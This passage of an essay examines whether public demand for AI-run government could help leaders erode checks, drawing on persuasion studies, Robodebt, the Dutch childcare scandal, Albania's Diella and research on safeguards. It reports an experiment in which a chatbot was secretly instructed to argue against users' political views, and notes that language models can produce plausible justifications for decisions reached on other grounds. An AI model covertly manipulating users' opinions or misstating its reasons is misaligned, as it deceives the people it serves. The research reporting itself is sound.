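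Supporters of delegation would probably disagree about whose AI should govern, so a leader could rely mainly on those who were already loyal. That may still be enough, since executive aggrandisement, according to Bermeo, tends to happen where a majority that supports it is already forming.

These objections are convincing against the idea that popular demand for AI would bring an autocrat to power. They are weaker against the more modest claim that such demand would make it easier for an already popular leader to dismiss officials and ignore courts. Public support can matter even where elites make the final decision, because resisting the leader is riskier for a general or a party colleague if most people approve of what the leader is doing.

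A leader who depends on popularity can also lose it. *Democracy in Trouble* compares pairs of similar countries, one where democracy survived an elected leader's attempts to dismantle it and one where it did not. The leaders who failed lost their positions because of serious mistakes, including major policy blunders. In the ECPS interview *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales argues that even heavily manipulated elections can remain competitive.

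A leader who had promised that AI would end incompetence would be particularly vulnerable if the system stopped thousands of pensions by mistake. But voters can punish the leader for the mistake only if they learn about it and can still remove the leader. They might not be able to if AI also ran the offices that register voters and count ballots.

### Whether chatbots could create the demand

Support for delegation may be too low in many countries to help a leader much, but a government or an AI company could try to raise it. Chatbots are an obvious tool because many people already trust them and they can argue with millions of users at once.

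AI systems can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' opinions about British policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and could earn cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

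AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a campaign for AI government would not need accurate claims to win people over.

However, the participants had agreed to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their views on a universal basic income, a regular payment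 from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the gap is that only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the covert group mentioned a basic income. 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy.

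Timing also contributed to the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. But even people who had discussed a relevant subject with the covert chatbot in the previous 24 hours changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is probably less convincing than a sustained argument.

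These results might also apply to a referendum on AI government. If a share *r* of voters each had one open conversation shortly before the vote, and it raised support among them by 21 points, total support would rise by 21 × *r* points. A campaign that needed 5 more points would have to reach about 24 per cent of voters. A campaign that started from 27 per cent support, the most that Pew's figures allow for the United States, could not win a majority even if every voter had the conversation.

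This calculation is probably too favourable to the campaign, for two reasons:

- **The effects fade.** After five to ten months, the effect of AI on opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points shrank at the same rate, about 3 would remain.
- **People may be harder to win over than to put off.** The 21 points average two groups, because the chatbot argued against whatever view each person held. Opponents of a basic income moved only about half as far as supporters did. If the same is true of delegation, a chatbot could do more to turn people against a court or an electoral commission than to make them want an AI government.

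A basic income was also a relatively easy subject for a chatbot to persuade people about, since few Americans have firm views on it. People might be more suspicious of a chatbot that argued for giving power to AI, or less suspicious if they trust that chatbot more than their politicians.

A company that used covert persuasion would also risk losing customers to its competitors. People who used the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than people who used the normal chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues also note that independent auditors could detect the bias in its answers. A government would have less to lose if people had to use its chatbot to claim a benefit or renew a passport, because they could not switch to another one.

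Large-scale persuasion therefore seems unlikely to create a majority for AI government where few people want one. It could still change the result of a close vote, where a shift of one point can be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the developers of the most persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions those systems will argue for. A company might sell its chatbot to both sides of most campaigns but refuse to sell it to opponents of AI government.

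### What would confirm or weaken the argument

Researchers could test most parts of the argument separately, without waiting for a leader to attempt the whole sequence.

| Part of the argument | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps a leader win a mandate | Candidates who promise to fight corruption with AI win more votes than those who promise to fight it by other means | The promise of AI makes no difference or costs votes |
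| Automation makes unlawful orders easier to hide | Investigations find more unlawful orders that nobody reported in automated agencies than in similar ones with human staff | Engineers, auditors and remaining staff report such orders just as often |
| The appearance of neutrality weakens courts | People approve less of a court that overrules an AI system than of one that overrules a minister | Approval is the same, or higher when the court overrules the AI system |
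| Public support influences what governments automate | Governments automate sensitive offices after support for AI rises, and hold back when it falls | Governments automate these offices regardless of public opinion |

Evidence on unlawful orders would be the hardest to collect, because researchers can count only the orders that come to light. A fall in staff complaints could mean either that officials had stopped reporting abuses or that there were fewer abuses to report.

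Votes are easier to study, because researchers could repeat Graham and Svolik's experiment with candidates who promise to dismiss officials for blocking the government's programme. Half of the candidates would replace the officials with loyal appointees, and the other half would replace them with an AI system controlled by the candidate's own office. If the candidates with the AI system lost clearly fewer votes, support for delegation would be shielding them from a penalty that voters would otherwise impose. If they lost just as many, voters would be treating the AI system as another loyal appointee.

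## What happened when governments let automated systems decide

Unlike experiments with imaginary candidates, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal can show what a real government does after its software has harmed people, because official inquiries questioned the ministers and civil servants involved. Robodebt used simple arithmetic on tax records, and the Dutch tax office used a statistical model to choose whom to check. Neither system was a modern AI agent, which can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. Albania's virtual minister, Diella, runs on much newer technology but has made few decisions, if any.

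### Robodebt

The Australian government used Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments it thought people should not have received. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department used tax records of yearly income. If the yearly total did not match what someone had reported, and they did not supply payslips to explain the difference, the system could spread the income evenly over 26 fortnights. This method, called income averaging, assumes steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time hours, as an expert who advised the inquiry points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of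 income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so it assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

The size of her false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earning A$1,000 in a fortnight would therefore cut the benefit by A$450, to A$50. The system calculates that the department overpaid the woman by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

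Now suppose a man also earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, but hides the income and claims the full benefit in those same fortnights. He neither works nor claims for the rest of the year. He does owe money, but averaging produces the same debt for him as for her.

| Claimant | Real income per fortnight on benefits | Income after averaging | Real debt | Debt under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
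| Woman who lost her job | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Man who hid his earnings | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |
| Someone who earned and reported A$1,000 all year | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 |

Robodebt was impartial in that it did the same calculation for everyone, without favouritism. But a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money, so the system treated honest and dishonest people alike. Its mistakes also mainly affected people with irregular work.

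These people could contest a debt, but they had to prove the department wrong. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from an employer that had since closed. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal its losses to the tribunal's second tier, which publishes its decisions, so few other people learned that the tribunal kept rejecting averaging.

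By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government still kept raising debts from income averaging alone until November 2019. That month the Federal Court ruled a debt of this kind unlawful, in a test case the government had conceded.

By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

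The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She also found it remarkable how little interest officials showed in whether the scheme was legal and how far they went to please ministers who wanted savings.

Her findings complicate the argument that human officials protect the public because they can refuse or speak out. Some did speak out. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists public servants among those whose concerns ministers dismissed or ignored for almost five years. It comes from the ministers' political opponents, but The New Daily also reports evidence that bureaucrats ignored advice about the scheme's legality. A caseworker's warning achieves little if everyone who could act on it wants the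 scheme to continue.

Taxpayers paid most of the financial cost of the mistake. Holmes recommended in a sealed chapter that authorities consider action against certain people, but the ministers who introduced the scheme did not have to repay anyone.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped some parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over minor mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A mother who had received €10,000 but could not show that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to return the whole €10,000.

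Parliament had passed the law behind these demands. The tax office chose how strictly to apply it and which software to use. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score based on how closely they resembled earlier ones that officials had judged incorrect. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents living legally in the Netherlands can qualify for the benefit, so nationality did not determine whether a claim was correct. Separately, the tax office admitted that it had scrutinized 11,000 people more closely because they had a second nationality.

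A model of this kind can make a group look riskier because officials suspected it and checked it more often. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and both make mistakes in 5 per cent of their claims. Officials check 400 families in the first group and 100 in the second, so they find 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. If the model treats every unchecked claim as correct, it will rate the first group as four times as risky, and officials who follow its ratings will check that group more again.

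The Dutch model did worse than Robodebt on impartiality because it singled people out by nationality. But it was used only to select whom to check. Officials decided which claims were wrong, and the strict reading of the law turned small errors into ruinous debts. Parents had been receiving such demands for years before the model existed. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the harm more evenly without making any single demand less severe.

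Parents could object to a repayment demand and go to court, but they could not contest a risk score they did not know about. Court challenges often failed because the highest administrative court accepted the rule of full repayment until October 2019. In 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, and that parents had been powerless to fight back (Dutch News, 2020). It also found that the emphasis on efficiency and preventing fraud left little or no room for individual circumstances (NL Times, 2020). A fraud investigation could start from what the committee called "an administrative error without malicious intent" (quoted by AP).

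The scandal became widely known in 2018, after a lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament pressed the tax office for information. By then marriages had ended and families had lost their homes. Social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many of those removals the tax office caused.

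One Dutch minister quit over the child benefits scandal in 2019, and the whole government resigned in January 2021 to show that it took responsibility, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). A second inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had failed to see that they were treating citizens unjustly, and that people's fundamental rights had been violated, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

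Compensating the victims has also been difficult. The government expected to compensate several thousand people but compensated 44,000. According to the newspaper NRC, at least 20,000 of them were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Each received at least €30,000, so these payments cost at least €600 million. Officials had warned against them. The state paid this compensation without looking closely at parents' circumstances, much as it had when it spent years demanding too much from them.

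### What carries over to modern AI

A current AI agent would probably not repeat Robodebt's mistake of averaging income. It could read payslips, notice that a woman's wages stopped in January and ask her what had happened. If governments could choose only between averaging and a capable agent, the agent would be much fairer.

But the department could have asked employers for fortnightly records in 2015, and it chose a cheaper method. A better system doesn't help if a minister sets a savings target and has the system send demands whenever a claimant fails to reply. Who bears the burden of proof is also a political choice, and a government could put it on claimants whatever software it used.

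Modern AI could make some errors harder to stop. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case, so one court ruling could discredit the whole method. An AI agent might misread one person's payslip, overlook a second person's illness and accept the same explanation from a third. A judge who overturned the first decision would have no reason to overturn the others, and lawyers would need thousands of records to show that the system was wrong too often.

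### Albania's Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Albania's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister to oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025).

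Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, so Diella's appointment was symbolic, according to TechBriefly's *Albania appoints Diella AI minister for public procurement* (2025). Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in law.

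The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), considers three grounds on which it might have heard the case:

- **Review of general rules.** The wording could have a legal effect on Rama personally, but it created no new powers or structures, so it was not a general rule that the court could review.
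- **A dispute between state bodies.** The members of parliament were not a party to any such dispute, and it had not harmed them directly.
- **The eligibility of an office-holder.** Whatever the decrees call it, Diella does not hold a constitutional office, so there was no office-holder whose eligibility the court could examine.

The opposition therefore lost partly because Diella is not legally a minister, which is close to what the opposition had argued. The court added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. If Diella ever picks the winner of a tender, a person or public body with the legal power to award the contract will still be responsible for the decision.

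That principle is important, but the court has not yet had to apply it to a real decision. An official who signed every recommendation unread would formally comply with it. The ruling also did little to change how people describe Diella. In November, a headline from the public broadcaster still called it a minister (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

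Diella is not known to have decided any contract award. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was still a chatbot in February 2026, and that the IT expert Besmir Semanaj saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In early November, Rama announced that people could talk to Diella for help finding services and filling in forms, and that 19 services had become easier to use, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*.

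Two weeks later the government presented a new system of centralised procurement. Rama said that a second avatar, Gjoni, would soon handle a series of procurements. He hoped that once Diella and Gjoni had much more control, people would believe that the right bidders had won, and losing bidders would be able to check the records page by page, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. At the end of 2026 the promise of September 2025 was still mostly unfulfilled, though the government had moved closer to testing it.

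Access to records would be an improvement if bidders dared to use it. Prosecutors investigating AKSHI for corruption suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders, IntelliNews reports. In December 2025 the authorities imposed security measures on eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The allegations remain unproven, but if they are true, software that cannot take a bribe would have solved only part of the problem, because it cannot help bidders who are too frightened to complain.

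The actor Anila Bisha is suing for €1 million in damages over the use of her face for Diella. Shehu reports that Bisha agreed to lend her face and voice to the chatbot for a year, then learned from a live broadcast that it was being presented as a member of the cabinet. The government denies her claim.

### Whether early popularity predicted anything

Nobody asked voters to approve income averaging or risk scores, so there is no measure of how popular either was at the start. The aim of catching benefit cheats probably had wide support, though that did not make either system accurate or lawful. The second Dutch inquiry described a "hardened political and social climate", in which few politicians had much to gain from defending suspects.

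Public opinion of Diella is also hard to measure. Rama had won his fourth term four months before he announced the appointment, so the election was not a vote on an AI minister. Early reactions were mixed, and one Facebook user predicted that "even Diella will be corrupted in Albania". The project won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, when the heads of the agency that ran it were already under investigation.

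Elections did little to stop the two older systems. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, after more than two years of public criticism of Robodebt and six months before the court ruling. In the Netherlands, the prime minister's party came first again in March 2021, two months after his government had resigned over the scandal. Voters had many other issues to consider, so these results don't mean that they approved of what had happened. But a system can also ruin the lives of a small minority and remain acceptable to nearly everyone else. Robodebt raised debts against fewer than 2 per cent of Australians, and the Dutch government compensated about one resident in 400.

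A court ruling on the method itself ended Robodebt, after years in which tribunals had corrected individual debts. The scheme was already over when Australian voters changed the government in 2022 and the new government set up the Royal Commission it had promised. In the Netherlands, the courts failed as a check on the tax office for most of the period, and journalists and members of parliament had to expose what it was doing.

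In Albania, the Constitutional Court has kept legal responsibility with people, and prosecutors are investigating the agency behind the Diella system. Neither has had to deal with a contract that Diella awarded. The first serious test will come when a losing bidder asks a court to overturn such a contract and the government has to show who made the decision and why.

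## How safeguards change public support

People who would let an AI system make a decision may still want to challenge the result. Most Europeans in IE University's 2024 survey accepted AI determining welfare payments, but few wanted the process to be fully automatic. More people might accept AI decisions if governments offered explanations, appeals and human control.

### What people value in an AI permit office

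*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,143 members of a British online panel in December 2019. Respondents compared pairs of systems for issuing work visas or residents' parking permits and chose the one they preferred. All the systems used AI, but other features varied at random. Some respondents read that officials had little discretion over parking permits, and others read that officials had a lot.

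| Effect on the chance that respondents choose a system, in percentage points | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is right 90% of the time, not 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| People can appeal | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| People can ask how the algorithm works | +3 | +5 | +3 |
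| Officials make 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| A private company developed the algorithm, not the government | −5 | – | – |

A right of appeal affected support at least as much as cutting the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent. How much of the decision officials made had little effect, and neither estimate of this effect for parking is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. More human involvement also did little to make up for other flaws, such as low accuracy.

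People who preferred apps to dealing with officials did not care how large a part officials played in visa decisions. But they valued accuracy, appeals and information about as much as everyone else did. People can therefore be comfortable with an algorithm making a decision and still want a way to contest it.

Human involvement seems to matter much more when a person has the final say. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems. Having a person make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 per cent.

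In every version of the British experiment, an administrator processed the application, even when the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision. Respondents may therefore have assumed that the administrator was in charge. They were also judging a system that decided other people's visas, while the job seekers were judging systems they might face themselves.

### What a 12-point effect means

These effects are not shares of the public, as a larger experiment shows. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment that asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and set either national or international rules. On average, people preferred safety,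 government authority and international rules. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 points, about four times as large as the other two gaps.

A gap of 12 points means that respondents chose about 56 per cent of the proposals that put safety first and 44 per cent of those that put innovation first. If the features of each proposal varied independently, the two proposals had the same priority in about half of the pairs, so priority could not affect those choices. In the other half, respondents must have chosen the safety-first proposal about 62 per cent of the time, since the average of 50 and 62 is 56.

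Safety could win 62 per cent of these pairs even if most people leaned towards innovation. For example, if 40 per cent of people always chose safety and the other 60 per cent chose it only 37 per cent of the time, safety would still win about 62 per cent of the pairs.

Preferences also varied by country. People preferred government to private authority in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents favoured national over international rules, while Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

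This experiment was about rules for AI, not about AI making government decisions. People might want strict rules so that governments can use AI safely, or to keep AI out of government altogether. The permit experiment has a related limit, because respondents had to choose one of two AI systems. Its results show that offering an appeal makes one AI system more popular than another, but not that it would persuade people who want neither.

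### Trust and the feeling of losing control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions, compared AI with human officials. Each participant read one description from each area and had to stay on each one for at least 30 seconds. After each description, they rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, for example whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected their lives. They also said whether the state should use more or less AI.

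Each description came in one of five versions. The last three in the table repeated the benefits of AI and then added a problem.

| Version | What participants read about tax returns | Felt loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Officials check returns by hand, which is slow and leads to some mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI benefits | AI checks returns within seconds, so refunds arrive sooner and costs fall | 4.50 |
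| Benefits and dependency | The tax office has laid off so many auditors that it can hardly correct the AI or go back to human checks | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | Auditors must sign every assessment but have no time to review most of them, and AI handles the first objection | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | The manufacturer won't disclose the system's rules or data, and the AI gives no reasons | 5.43 |

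Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control. When participants read about the same benefits along with one of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the human version. Depending on the problem, 65.6 to 70.5 per cent of those who read about one wanted less AI.

The share of participants who felt a lack of control rose from 45.4 per cent in the human version to 81.6 per cent in the dependency version. The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share in the human version who wanted more AI, so one of the figures may be an error. The share who wanted more AI fell to 23 per cent among people who read only about the benefits, perhaps because they felt the government described already used enough.

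The human officials in the descriptions were slow and made mistakes, so trust may have risen mainly because participants preferred a better service, rather than because AI provided it. A version with fast, accurate officials would have tested this.

The researchers warn of "failure by success". A government might win trust with faster services, use AI more widely as a result, and then lose that trust as people discover the problems. The results are consistent with this, but the researchers compared reactions to different descriptions and did not track opinions over time.

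The experiment also shows more about the harm of missing safeguards than about the benefit of adding them, because no version described an AI system with a working appeal or an independent audit. Participants who read only about the benefits may have assumed that the usual protections still applied. If so, telling them about an appeal would have raised their trust only a little, whereas learning there was no proper review would have come as a shock. The wording may have added to the effect, since the contestability version called the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus".

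### Safeguards that exist only on paper

People who assume that safeguards work are easy to mislead. A government could add an appeals process that rarely overturns decisions, or an official who approves every decision, and gain public acceptance for a system that is still unaccountable.

The hiring experiment suggests that this could happen. A right of appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 16 points, an explanation by 13 and an independent bias audit by 7. Respondents valued the appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If they valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in the less accurate system, where a perfect appeal would help 30 of every 100 qualified applicants rather than 10.

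Wang and colleagues suggest that people value procedures partly for their own sake, for example because an appeal treats them with respect. But respondents read only that a person would review a rejection, not how often this changed the result, so an appeal that almost never succeeded might have been just as popular.

Suppose two benefits agencies each wrongly refuse 2,000 people a year. The first has a long appeal form and reviewers who are reluctant to overrule the AI system. Only 10 per cent of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, and half of them win, so the agency corrects 100 mistakes. At the second, 60 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of them win, so it corrects 960. Both agencies can truthfully say they offer a right of appeal, although the first leaves 95 per cent of its mistakes uncorrected.

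Robodebt showed that a system can remain unaccountable even when people win their appeals, if the government keeps using the method the tribunal rejected.

Human oversight may be even easier to fake. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved, but that humans have overseen such systems poorly. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms are rubber stamps in practice.

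A more effective safeguard can be less popular with the people who have to use it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that people relied on AI less blindly if they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. But people preferred and trusted designs that did not require this. An agency that asked its caseworkers which design they liked might choose the one that protects claimants less.

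*Humanwashing* (2026) criticises using the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without saying what the human does. It also describes how law can encourage this. A proposed EU AI liability directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to claim that one did.

People object to symbolic safeguards when they know the safeguards are symbolic. In the contestability version of the British experiment, a human signed every tax assessment, yet participants felt almost as great a loss of control as those who read that nobody could understand the system. The German budget experiment had a similar result. In both experiments, however, the researchers told participants that the signature was symbolic. A government has little reason to tell people this unless someone makes it publish how long officials spend on each case and how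 often they overrule the system.

### Why announcements have little effect

Vague promises seem to win much less support than the choice experiments suggest. BELSPO's *Digital (R)evolution in Belgian Federal Government*, a report on research for Belgium's science policy office, describes two experiments with 1,269 and 756 people. All participants read about three government AI projects, which would find damaged roads, flag tax returns for fraud checks and track crowds through mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy.

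Some participants then read messages about safeguards. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest give the wording in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. One message promised that the AI's decisions would always be "completely explainable" and that the government would use AI only in citizens' interest. Another said that civil servants who understood AI would thoroughly evaluate its results before anyone made a final decision. Other messages covered legal supervision, discrimination and data security.

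None of these messages, alone or combined, clearly raised trust in government or support for the projects. People's existing attitudes, such as their concern about privacy, predicted trust and support much better. One participant wrote that the authorities had withheld benefits because a computer mixed up the participant's date with their mother's. A paragraph about ethical AI is unlikely to change the mind of someone with that experience.

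The experiments may have missed a small effect, but they imply that governments cannot gain much consent just by announcing that their AI is ethical. They also suggest the choice experiments overstate how much a safeguard would change opinion in ordinary life. Respondents who compare two systems side by side can easily see when one lacks an appeal process, and they have little reason to doubt that the listed features exist. Citizens usually deal with only one tax office, so they have nothing to compare it with, and they may not believe its promises.

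Many people have such doubts. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of people in its member countries were confident that government agencies using AI would keep human oversight and the final say in critical areas, while 36 per cent were not. Only 34 per cent expected agencies to be open about how they use AI. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was the factor most strongly linked to optimism about its use of AI. That link may exist just because people who trust the state expect it to do both well, but it fits the Belgian finding that existing attitudes matter more than a new announcement.

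Giving people something to do may reassure them more than a promise does. In a third Belgian experiment, with 402 people, those who saw a list of the data that agencies could exchange trusted the government less than a control group did. Those who could also tick which data they would share trusted it about as much as the control group. The project was hypothetical, so their choices had no effect on anyone's data. A government could offer a similar choice on a real website and ignore the answers.

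Almost all of this evidence concerns administrative decisions. Pickering and colleagues conclude that the legitimacy of AI in parliament depends both on safeguards and on whether it fits what people expect of their representatives. A good appeals process might lead someone to accept an algorithm that issues parking permits, but she might still not want an algorithm to write parking laws.

Researchers could test whether symbolic safeguards win as much support as effective ones by telling some respondents that appeals correct 5 per cent of wrong decisions and others that they correct 50 per cent. If both groups supported the system equally, a government would not become more popular by making appeals more effective. If support rose with the success rate, publishing that rate would give the government a reason to improve it.

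## Which institutional limits hold against a majority

A government that needs votes has a reason to keep the safeguards that voters like. A majority that sees them as an obstacle has a reason to remove them, and in Bermeo's cases elected leaders mostly did this legally. Four questions help to judge whether a limit on AI decisions would survive such a majority:

- Can an ordinary majority repeal it?
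- Who can invoke it?
- Does it depend on the people it restrains?
- Does it work fast enough?

A limit can pass some of these tests and still fail. Suppose a constitution guarantees every benefit claimant the right to appeal, but the minister appoints the appeal panel and the panel takes three years to rule. An ordinary majority couldn't abolish the right and any claimant could use it, but it would hardly restrain the minister.

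### Constitutional limits on handing over power

An ordinary majority, more than half of the votes in parliament, can pass or repeal most laws. Changing a constitution often takes more. In Germany it takes two thirds of both chambers, and no majority may abolish the principle that all state authority comes from the people. A law that gave an AI system the final say over legislation would probably violate this principle, because voters could not replace the system at an election.

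A single election can give one side two thirds of the seats. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's alliance won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats, and it replaced the constitution a year later without needing any opposition votes. A British government does not need two thirds, because Parliament can change any law by a simple majority.

Constitutions also limit how far a parliament may pass its powers to someone else. The German parliament can let ministers issue regulations, but the law has to specify their content, purpose and scope. The US Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges have applied this test leniently, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for failing it since the 1930s. A law requiring an AI system to set "fair and reasonable" energy prices might also be upheld, unless judges decided that only bodies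 run by people can receive such powers.

Rules that office-holders must be persons are clearer but easy to work around, because an AI system can make an office-holder's decisions without holding the office. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge to Diella partly because Diella held no constitutional office.

Under German administrative law, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the case involves no discretion or judgement. This would rule out most of the complex decisions at the second level of the scale. However, the rule is an ordinary law, so a simple majority could repeal it.

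### Judicial review and the duty to give reasons

Courts can annul official decisions that break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes, for example, that American courts must set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". This power depends largely on officials having a duty to give reasons, because people can rarely show that a decision was arbitrary without knowing why it was made.

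In 2017 the highest administrative court in the Netherlands applied this duty to software the government used in issuing permits for nitrogen emissions. The court required the government to publish the software's choices, data and assumptions so that people could challenge them. But knowing the reasons for a decision does not help people if judges approve of the rule behind it, and the same court kept accepting the full repayment rule in the childcare benefits scandal for another two years.

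AI also makes written reasons less informative, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for a decision it reached on other grounds. A judge would learn more by having an expert change one fact in the case, such as the applicant's address, and run the system again.

Where a constitution guarantees judicial review, an ordinary majority usually cannot abolish it. However, usually only people directly affected by a decision can ask for a review, and a determined government may be able to replace the judges, as Turkey's did. A judge can suspend a decision within days, but a final ruling may take years.

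### The right to human involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. In both cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

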